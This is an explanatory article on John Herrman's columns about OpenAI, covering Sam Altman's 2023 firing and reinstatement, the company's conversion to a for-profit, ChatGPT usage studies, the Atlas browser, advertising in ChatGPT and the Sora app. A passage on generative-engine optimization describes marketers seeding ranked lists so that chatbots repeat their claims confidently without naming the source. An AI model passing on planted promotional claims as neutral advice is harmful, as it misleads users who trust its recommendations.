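# John Herrman on OpenAI's corporate strategy and Sam Altman

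## John Herrman's column and OpenAI's change from laboratory to company

John Herrman is an American journalist who writes "Screen Time", the technology column of New York Magazine and its news site Intelligencer. He often writes about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research charity and is now a mass-market business that sells subscriptions and advertising. The change involved a failed attempt to fire Altman, two years of legal restructuring and a lawsuit by one of the founders.

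Herrman covered social media before he covered AI. He started at Gizmodo and Popular Mechanics, edited BuzzFeed's technology section, co-edited The Awl (a small New York site about media and culture), and then reported for the New York Times, according to *New York Magazine hires Herrman to cover tech* (Roush, 2022). At the Times he covered Twitter's ambitions and Amazon's made-up brands and doorbell cameras, and wrote a magazine story on Facebook and partisan politics. New York Magazine hired him in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared.

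Herrman tends to judge a technology company by what it sells and what it stands to gain. In an undated post on Bluesky, he complained that talk of "utility" helps technology companies, which are really "trying to lock people in and keep them engaged". He treats predictions about AI similarly. In *Screen Time*, Herrman (2024) discussed an anonymous account on X that had promised the arrival of superhuman AI that night, and traced the excitement to a rumoured code name and a photograph of strawberries that Altman had posted minutes earlier.

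### A charity with a company inside it

Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts that Altman and Musk had both voiced grave concerns about the dangers of AI. The founding documents commit the nonprofit to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, benefits humanity. Building AGI is not itself the stated purpose. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former employees based their case against the company's conversion on that distinction.

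Large AI models need a great deal of computing power, and donations did not cover the cost. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could receive a share of future profits, up to a fixed multiple of their investment. Anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, including the power to dismiss its chief executive, and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Altman held no shares, so he lacked the special class of stock with extra votes that many technology founders use to protect themselves.

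The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) described the result as "a beast with two masters". For three years the arrangement caused little public trouble. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became a hit. The article quotes reporting in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, whose source told them that after the launch OpenAI "could no longer make a case for being an idealistic research lab", because customers were waiting. Microsoft's investment reached about $13 billion.

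### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit board had six members that autumn: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November those four fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. In their statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman* reproduces, their one stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering the board's work, but they gave no example. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security, and called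 it a breakdown in communication.

Investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital began pressing for Altman's return almost immediately. Altman wanted the whole board replaced, and talks continued through Sunday but failed. The directors had made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive, but she was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by announcing that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.

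That gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. By Monday more than 500 of them had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, and within three days the count had passed 700, nearly the entire company. Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with" its mission. That was defensible for the directors of a charity, but intolerable to Microsoft and to employees who were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of close to $90 billion.

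Even Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The directors gave way late on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November, five days after the firing, Altman announced that he was coming back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman a week later, Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*.

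Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an outside investigation, and Brockman also lost his seat. Less than four months later, in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished its review, which attributed the firing to a loss of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same day, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports.

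### What the directors knew

Nine days after the firing, Hendrix (2023) wrote in *The Saga at OpenAI* that the directors' reasons were still unclear. The first concrete account to emerge involved Toner. She had co-written a paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too favourable to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. He confronted her and then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared these conversations, some concluded that he had misrepresented their colleagues as already favouring her removal.

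Later accounts added incidents that the directors had not made public. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. By her account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, the model then in preparation, when it had approved only one. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an adapted extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. According to that extract, the directors had already found that Altman "had not been forthcoming" on a range of issues, including a breach of the safety panel's rules.

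Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the fullest version in The New Yorker on 6 April 2026, in an investigation of some 18,000 words. Its main documents are memos that Sutskever compiled in the autumn of 2023. A summary of the article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, describes roughly seventy pages of workplace messages, personnel documents and commentary, which Sutskever sent to fellow directors as disappearing messages. He accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures. A list of Altman's patterns of behaviour began with "Lying". Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of their existing worries. In Italy, Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) said the investigation portrayed Altman as a chronic liar.

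Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Sutskever's memos argue only one side, and within days of the firing he signed a letter asking for Altman's return. The books and the New Yorker article rely on many of the same former directors and executives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The GPT-4 episode is firmer because it depends on how many approvals the panel gave. If Hagey is right about the number, the directors had caught Altman in a false statement about a safety check, and in November 2023 they chose not to tell the staff or the public. If they had, fewer people might have signed the letter.

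### The restructuring

The crisis had shown OpenAI's investors, who had put billions into the company, that four directors of a charity could dismiss its head without owing investors any duty. To address this, OpenAI published a plan on 27 December 2024 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The charity would hold shares in it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The original plan would also have ended the nonprofit board's control of the company.

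Investors had tied tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI completing the change on time, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). A funding round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank required OpenAI to finish by the end of 2025, and an earlier round allowed two years. A public benefit corporation suited these investors because it does not limit what they can earn.

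OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. *Not for Private Gain* urged them in April 2025 to stop the plan. On 5 May, OpenAI dropped its plan to make the company independent of the charity, which would instead keep control. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, thought this retreat might replace one problem with another.

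Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had worked on the campaign against the conversion, thought the concession was nearly worthless. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, he argued that the change of legal form caused most of the harm by itself. The charity had run the business and could stop a dangerous product directly, but after the change it would instead choose the directors of a separate company, who would have shareholders to consider. The power to appoint a board is real, but November 2023 had shown how hard it is to use that kind of power against staff and investors who want something else.

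OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake worth $130 billion, enough by Quartz's reckoning to make it the wealthiest foundation in America. The division at closing was roughly this:

| Holder | Share of the company | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26 percent | appoints and removes the company's directors; its safety committee can halt the release of a model |
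| Microsoft | about 27 percent | rights under its commercial agreement with OpenAI |
| Employees and other investors | about 47 percent | ordinary shareholders' rights |

Nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so at the outset the overseers were largely overseeing themselves.

There is a separate dispute over whether the charity got a fair price. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi objected that it had given up too much. Under the old cap, the charity owned all profits above the investors' limit, and if AGI proves as lucrative as OpenAI's leaders predict, those distant profits were its most valuable asset. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee whom Zvi quotes, replied that the outdoor-clothing maker Patagonia and Anthropic have the same corporate form, and that the foundation's holding was worth only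 slightly less than the whole of Anthropic. This answers a complaint about how much the charity received, but does not address what it held before.

On OpenAI's tenth birthday, in December 2025, the newsletter Platformer published a column headlined *OpenAI is a normal company now*. *ChatGPT Got Your Attention. Now It'll Do Anything to Keep It* (2025), Herrman's column of 14 December in Daily Intelligencer, describes what a normal company does when it loses its lead. OpenAI had been early with its product and its fundraising, he wrote, and for a while its models were better than anything else available to the public. By the end of 2025, Google, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI had caught up. OpenAI had lost talent and taken on "enormous financial commitments", and it could convince fewer people that it alone could build the most valuable product in the world. In Herrman's reading, a company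 in that position branches out and tries to get more use out of the product that already works.

Musk tried to undo the conversion in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of stealing a charity. According to Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*, he put the sum at stake at $134 billion and asked three weeks before trial that the money go to the charity instead of to him. The article also notes that xAI would gain from a crippled OpenAI. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported that day in *Musk vs. Altman* that almost nobody expected Musk to win. By 21 May, CounterPunch's *Mirrors of Greed* (2026) was describing the suit in terms that suggest he had misjudged it.

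OpenAI has made its later plans on the assumption that the conversion stands. According to AllMind's *OpenAI says its ads business is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider report, the company was preparing in the summer of 2026 to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of the year, and advertising was already a "material share" of its business. A listing would add public shareholders to a company whose directors are appointed by a charity.

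### Products or honesty

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in 2024 that the crisis had really been about OpenAI's shift from research to products. Reporting from that week partly supports him. Sources told the technology journalist Kara Swisher that OpenAI's first developer conference, on 6 November 2023, had been a turning point, with Altman pushing "too far, too fast" for Sutskever and his allies. CJR described a similar split between Toner's caution and Altman's drive to raise money and speed up.

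The rival view is that the directors meant what they said, and fired Altman because they could not believe him. Lightcap, who wanted Altman back, supported this view at the time by ruling out safety as the cause. So did Shear, the directors' own appointee, according to Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*. WilmerHale's review reached the same conclusion. In May 2026 former directors criticised Altman's honesty again, this time under oath, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported. Altman had to answer the charge from the witness stand.

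The second view has better evidence about the directors' motive. But the incidents that destroyed their trust mostly involved product releases: the approvals for GPT-4 and the breach of the safety panel's rules. A laboratory that only published research would have had far fewer releases to be candid or evasive about. The commercial shift also explains the outcome better than anything in Sutskever's memos. By November 2023, the staff and Microsoft had too much invested in ChatGPT's success to let a charity's board put it at risk.

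Herrman's December 2025 column is closer to Narayanan's view, though only by extension, because it concerns the company two years after the firing. He attributes OpenAI's behaviour to its rivals, its costs and its need to keep people using ChatGPT. A truthful chief executive would have faced the same rivals and costs, so Herrman's argument does not depend on whether Altman misled the board.

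## ChatGPT as a consumer product: uses, search, browser and advertising

Herrman's December 2025 column centers on OpenAI's need to keep people using ChatGPT. Three months earlier, he had written about the best available evidence on what they use it for, a study in which OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming analyzed users' messages. Herrman concluded that people use ChatGPT much as they used the web. He also remarked that the data did not suggest that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the most capable people, was approaching.

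### What people ask for

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's own summary of the study, says ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the study came out and puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. AI Humanist's *More personal, less professional* describes the main dataset as 1.1 million randomly selected messages sent between June 2024 and July 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models sort the messages into categories and did not read them. The percentages therefore depend on the models' judgement, and some messages, such as a request to check whether an email sounds too blunt, could reasonably fit more than one category.

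The broadest classification sorted messages by what the user wanted. In 49 percent of messages, users were "asking" for information or advice. In another 40 percent they were "doing", which meant having the model produce something, such as a draft, a plan or code. The remaining 11 percent were "expressing", mostly personal reflection and play. By topic, about three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. Programming, which gets a lot of attention in the technology press, made up 4.2 percent of messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

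*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that messages were split about equally between work and other uses in June 2024, but that roughly 73 percent were unrelated to work by July 2025. Work use more than tripled in that time, while personal use grew about eightfold. Writing was the largest category at work, with 40 percent of requests, according to *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. People mostly asked the chatbot to edit, translate or criticise existing text.

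Herrman's comparison with the web fits the "asking" half of messages well. People look up recipes and current events, as they did with Google, though they often add details about themselves that they would not have typed into a search engine. They also ask for tutoring and ideas, which they might once have sought on forums and how-to sites. The comparison fits the "doing" messages less well, because a search engine could help a user find a sample cover letter but not rewrite their own.

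*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study that shares its main title with the Deming paper, analyzes 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was again personal in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. But "expressive" conversations, in which someone discloses something personal while asking for something concrete, had grown to a fifth or more of use. That share can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 11 percent, because people who donate their chat histories may not be typical and the study defines the category in its own way. Still, the growth suggests another difference from the old web, which offered such exchanges only in places, such as anonymous forums.

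The remark about superintelligence is harder to defend. Usage data record what customers ask for, and weak and strong models alike can suggest a substitute for buttermilk. OpenAI's study also covered only consumer plans, leaving out the business accounts that do much of the more demanding work. In October 2026, thirteen months after Herrman's column, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in "The Mathocalypse", along with OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. No one could have predicted either result from the figures on recipes and email.

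The four-country study found that the share of conversations in which people delegated a task to ChatGPT did not grow over three years, even though the models improved enormously in that time. That share is therefore a poor measure of the technology's progress.

Herrman's remark still holds as a point about the business. A company can prove theorems and still depend for much of its income on people who want a weekly meal plan. A breakthrough in complexity theory gives those customers little reason to stay when they could take most of their questions to Google's Gemini or another chatbot at any time.

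### Search, the browser and habit

If people ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine, the chatbot's owner has to consider what made Google strong. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, which let the chatbot draw on current web pages as well as its training. This made ChatGPT a better substitute for Google for people who had already opened it, but OpenAI still had to get people to open ChatGPT first.

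Google solved that problem with a browser. Chrome's address bar, the "omnibox", doubles as a search box. Anything a person types there that isn't an address becomes a Google search by default, and few people think about it. Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin* attributes search companies' interest in browsers to this box and the habit it creates. ChatGPT, by contrast, was a website or app that users had to remember to visit.

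OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT, for Apple's Mac computers on 21 October 2025. A single box serves as chatbot, search engine and address bar (Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*). A button on every page opens a side conversation about what the user is reading. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* describes Atlas as an attempt to do for ChatGPT what Chrome does for Google search, and as otherwise little different from Chrome.

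OpenAI offered higher usage limits to people who made Atlas their default browser and kept it as the default. Such an incentive from a browser was new to the technology blog Daring Fireball, whose *Thoughts, Observations, and Links Regarding ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes the promotion as "simultaneously clever and icky".

A browser can also give OpenAI data on what users read and buy elsewhere, beyond what they tell ChatGPT. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* lists this tracking among OpenAI's gains, together with control over the infrastructure that AI agents need. For example, if the browser handles a user's logins, an agent can place orders for that user. Atlas's "browser memories" feature keeps track of pages the user has visited. In an example from The Atlantic, a person looking for dinner ideas can have it recall a recipe from last week. An advertiser could learn a good deal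 about that person's cooking from the same record.

Intelligencer's *Why Sam Altman Really Wants You to Use OpenAI's New Browser* noted that OpenAI usually rushes to be first, but this time had entered a crowded market. Google and Microsoft were already adding AI to Chrome and Edge, and smaller companies such as Perplexity and Opera had AI browsers too. Most of the newcomers run on Chromium, the open-source code that underlies Chrome. The column observed that their designers had mostly settled on a chat panel at the right of the screen, and suggested that this panel might become the current era's omnibox. If so, Google can offer the same panel in a browser that people already have.

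It was unclear whether Atlas would win many users. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted by Daring Fireball, considered the security and privacy risks of browser agents "insurmountably high" and found the agent mode painfully slow to watch. Lee (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, recalled that Altman and Microsoft had made similar promises when they put ChatGPT's technology into Bing more than two years earlier, yet Google's dominance had barely changed. He still thought Atlas was worth releasing, even if its market share stayed tiny. Google's share of search had already fallen below 90 percent for the first time since 2015, a drop that Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Killing Search and SEO* attributes to people taking their questions to AI tools. With almost nine-tenths of the market, Google was not in immediate trouble, but OpenAI had caused this decline mostly with its chatbot, before it had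 a browser.

### Marketers and the chatbot's answers

As people turn to chatbots for recommendations, businesses are trying to get their brands into the answers. Herrman's August 2025 column covered this practice, called generative-engine optimization (GEO). It is the successor to search-engine optimization (SEO), which businesses have practised for some 25 years by arranging web pages so that Google ranks them highly. New York Magazine ran the column under the headline "SEO Is Dead. Say Hello to GEO", and in the line beneath described GEO as "all about trying to trick AI chatbots".

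Evan Bailyn, who runs the marketing agency First Page Sage, told the Medill Spiegel Research Center that chatbots rely on a ranked list if its criteria look good and "it seems a little scientific". A company that appears in two or three such lists, preferably beside words like "top" or "best", is likely to appear when somebody asks a chatbot for a recommendation. Readers of a search page can at least see that a list comes from a marketing agency, but a chatbot may repeat the list's claims confidently without naming the source.

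Some marketers disputed the column's premise. Just Minute's *SEO is Dead, Say Hello to GEO*, a trade newsletter, quoted the headline and complained that there were "so many things wrong here". Bailyn's own method partly supports the newsletter, because it starts with ranking among the top five results on Google. Chatbots that search the web draw much of their material from what search engines rank, so SEO contributes to GEO. This weakens the column's headline more than its warning, because sellers were already influencing what ChatGPT recommended without paying OpenAI.

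### From "last resort" to Ads Manager

In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) recalls that he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said that ads "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with those of the company providing the service. But he said he would accept ads if they were the only way to give everybody in the world access to great services.

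In December 2024 an OpenAI representative said the company had no current plans for advertising. Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024) reported the statement and noted that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October and was losing billions of dollars a year. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had worked at Facebook and run the grocery service Instacart, to lead its consumer applications, and many people in the industry took this as a sign that ads were coming. In December 2025 users complained that ChatGPT was showing them promotions for other companies' apps. OpenAI switched these off, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, conceded that "anything that feels like an ad needs to be handled with care" (Weatherbed, *OpenAI says it’s disabled ad-like app promotions in ChatGPT*).

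OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no plans for ads in Gemini (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Tests began in the United States on 9 February. After 26 March OpenAI extended them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it announced pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to updates on its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), where it called the early results "encouraging".

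ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription at $8 a month. Plus, Pro, business and education accounts do not get them. Ads appear in a labelled block below the answer. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a grocery delivery ad below an answer about recipes. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics. It chooses ads by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Users can turn the personalization off. Mobile Dev Memo's *OpenAI embraces the inevitable* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principles, which include a promise never to sell conversations to advertisers.

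Since 5 May, advertisers have been able to buy space themselves through Ads Manager, or through agencies such as WPP and Publicis. Coinlive's *OpenAI launches advertising platform* puts OpenAI's advertising revenue targets at $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030, and the number of ChatGPT users at 900 million. The firmest indication of actual revenue is the report from the summer that advertising already made up a "material share" of the business.

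This year's target of $2.5 billion comes to less than $3 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users. With the same number of users, the 2030 target would come to about $111 each, more than the price of a year of Go, although ChatGPT may have many more users by then. This year's target is also less than a fifth of the $14 billion that internal projections had OpenAI losing by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026).

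Herrman had good reason to expect ads in ChatGPT. He had already written that technology companies have always tried to lock people in, and his December column explained why OpenAI needed to get more out of ChatGPT. The announcement came a month later. By then, though, the forecast was common. Mobile Dev Memo's author had long called ads in ChatGPT inevitable, and Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had been predicting them almost since the chatbot's launch. Herrman's analysis is more useful for explaining why Altman's dislike of ads had so little effect. OpenAI had costs that subscriptions did not cover and hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing.

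### Access and divided loyalty

OpenAI defends the ads with a justification Altman had left open in 2024. Briefly's *OpenAI Explains Its Ad Policy After Those Brutal Super Bowl Commercials* reports that Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, said the ads would "democratize" access to the best models by making it cheaper to improve the free and low-cost tiers. He also said that the model a person is talking to does not control the ads.

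The venture-capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, agrees with Thompson that ads were coming, and argues that they are the best way to bring an internet service to the most people. Its *Putting ads in AI* treats much of the distaste for them as a "luxury belief", one people adopt for appearances. This is partly right, since someone who can afford $20 a month for Plus loses nothing if OpenAI refuses advertising, while a student on the free tier might get a weaker model or a lower limit. But showing that ads can pay for access does not meet Altman's stronger condition, that nothing else could.

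ChatGPT also has unusually good information for targeting ads. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, explains that Google's ads work because a search reveals what someone wants at that moment, and Meta's because the company knows so much about its users. ChatGPT could combine both advantages, since people tell it at length what they want and it can draw on their earlier conversations.

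Critics object to that combination. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, argues that advertisers become a second group of customers, with more money than the users. In its view, the developer then starts shaping users to suit advertisers instead of improving the tool for users. Altman made much the same point at Harvard, before OpenAI had an advertising business.

OpenAI's main reply is that ads do not influence answers. The evidence so far supports this, at least for the format of the ads. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* ranks possible formats from obvious to hidden, and places OpenAI's separate blocks at the obvious end. OpenAI has ruled out putting promotions within the advice itself, where they would be far harder to notice.

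But the promise covers only the chatbot's answers, and the objection is broader. A company can keep advertisers from influencing any answer and still consider them when deciding how much the chatbot remembers, how often it suggests another question and which features to build first. It would have a reason to prefer long, frequent and revealing conversations, including the personal ones that are becoming more common in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Checking answers for bias would not reveal whether advertising had influenced these decisions.

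The pressure from advertising also falls unevenly, because subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans don't see ads. By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, and people in the poorest countries are the least likely to pay $20 a month to avoid ads.

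## Products beyond the chatbot: the Sora video app and the Jony Ive device

On 30 September 2025, about four months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI launched the Sora app, a social network for AI-generated video, together with a new video model, Sora 2. The app closely resembled the services on which Meta and TikTok sell ads. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the first Sora model, from February 2024, to GPT-1, the company's first GPT language model. OpenAI thought Sora 2 might be the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

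### How the app worked

At first the app ran only on iPhones, and people in the United States and Canada needed an invitation to join. A user typed a description and got back a ten-second clip a few minutes later, as Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* recounts from a launch-day trial. Users could send clips to friends or post them to a feed much like TikTok's, which could show the latest clips, clips from people they followed, or a "For You" selection.

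The main novelty was the "cameo", a digital copy of a user's face and voice. To make one, the user read some numbers aloud to the phone's camera and moved their head as the app directed. After that they could put themselves into any scene they could describe, and could let friends, or everybody on the app, do the same with them. Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, illustrated this with Herrman, whom he followed on the app. Herrman could prompt a video of Read dancing like an influencer and pulling exaggerated cartoon faces, according to Read, in *Can OpenAI build a social network?*

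Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that OpenAI's team told reporters Sora was meant to encourage creativity among real-world friends over passive watching. Downloaded clips carried a visible watermark, and parents could decide whether the app would interrupt a teenager's feed after a long stretch of scrolling. But users could easily make clips of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI initially took an opt-out approach to copyright.

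### Herrman's forecast and the app's decline

In his October 2025 column on Sora, Herrman described early excitement followed by fatigue. He compared the app with Midjourney, an image generator that many people first tried in 2022. He argued that the clips interested the people who made them and their friends but looked to others like "slop", a common insult for AI-generated material made in bulk with little care.

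Herrman's distinction matters because a social network needs an audience of strangers. Someone who prompts a clip enjoys seeing their own idea on screen, and a friend may enjoy seeing them in it, but a stranger scrolling past gets neither pleasure. If that is right, Sora could be great fun for a group of friends for two weeks and still fail to become another TikTok, where people spend hours watching videos by strangers.

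The app's first week partly supported Herrman's view. Read thought Sora had taken off and Vibes had not because cameos let people see themselves and their friends. But clips of Jake Paul, a YouTuber and boxer who had let anyone use his likeness, increasingly filled the main feed. Few viewers can have known Paul personally, so Herrman's idea of a circle of friends has to include celebrities whom viewers feel they know.

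Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly estimates from the research firm Appfigures: 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January 2026. IBTimes UK puts February at about 1.1 million, roughly a third of the peak. The totals include Android downloads, which OpenAI added after the launch, so some of the rise to November came from the app being available on more phones.

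These figures fit Herrman's forecast, but they count new installations, so they don't show whether existing users grew tired of the app. Neowin also reports that spending in the app fell, which is closer to the fatigue he described.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, less than seven months after launch, and the company scheduled the version that outside developers could build into their own software to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which was to license more than 200 characters for use in AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, a source told Axios.

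OpenAI said it was closing Sora to narrow its focus and save staff and computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and that OpenAI was prioritizing products for businesses. That July, Altman said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. But Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes Sora's closure to the computing power it consumed.

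Herrman was right that the excitement would fade, but his point about friends and strangers only partly explains why Sora ended. OpenAI uses far more computing power for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also has a much larger audience. Sora's computing bill became hard to justify as its audience shrank, and it would have risen if the audience had grown.

The Midjourney comparison may also suit Sora's possible future. Midjourney has lasted as a subscription service for people who want pictures for some purpose, long after casual users lost interest. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a possible revival of the model. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa was in talks to take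 over Sora and sell it as a tool for film-makers. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

### Read and Newport on the same launch

Read considered the app as a business. He expected OpenAI to take in about $12.7 billion in 2025, a lot for a young company but far less than the $164 billion Meta took in with a user base of roughly comparable size. Because most ChatGPT users paid nothing, Read thought OpenAI was bound to be tempted by Meta's advertising model. People were already using ChatGPT to make attention-seeking material and posting it on other companies' networks, so he reasoned that OpenAI might as well host it and sell the advertising itself.

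He doubted that this would work, because of the cost of each video. TikTok and Instagram pay very little to store and show one more clip, and their users bear the cost of making it. On Sora, OpenAI also paid to generate each clip. It could have saved money by encouraging people to watch more and create less, but Read believed that creating was the main attraction. He thought Sora might be the moment OpenAI joined the advertising-funded platforms, or it might be an attempt to become the next Meta that failed because of the technology's economics.

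The second outcome is close to what happened to the app. Read also explains why more fully than Herrman does, because he identifies the cost that OpenAI later gave as a reason for closing it. The first outcome partly came true when OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT, where an answer costs much less to produce than a video.

In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport also noted the expense. He wrote that making clips required a $20 subscription, whereas Read described the app as free, but they agreed that TikTok was far cheaper to run. Newport thought it hardly mattered whether the app lasted, but he was struck that OpenAI had released it at all. He argued that a company that expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon would not chase quick money from ads beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling. He concluded that OpenAI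 had realised its invention was impressive but not powerful enough to transform the world by itself.

Newport infers OpenAI's private expectations from one product, which is weak evidence. The company could have expected enormous advances and still needed money to reach them, or it could have let an enthusiastic team try something. What OpenAI did next also counts against his argument. Within six months it gave up the app to save computing power for other work, and kept the Sora researchers on simulating the physical world for robotics. A year after the launch, its models were proving famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science. Newport was more accurate about the direction of the consumer business, since OpenAI did introduce advertising.

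### The io purchase and the promises

Sora reached its users through Apple's App Store, and most people who use ChatGPT on the go do so on a phone running Apple's or Google's software. OpenAI's largest attempt to avoid relying on those companies is a device of its own. In May 2025, it announced that it was buying io Products for $6.5 billion. Jony Ive, who had led design at Apple and shaped the iPhone, founded the small hardware company. Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. He directs the work from his own design firm, LoveFrom, alongside an OpenAI hardware group of more than 400 people, according to Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*.

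Altman and Ive have promised a lot from the device without saying what it is. In the video announcing the purchase, Altman said he had been living with a prototype and praised it in superlatives (Fortune, 2025). By October, Ive was talking about 15 to 20 "really compelling product ideas" and a "family of products". The following month, Altman described early prototypes as "simple" and less distracting than a smartphone, and promised that the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life".

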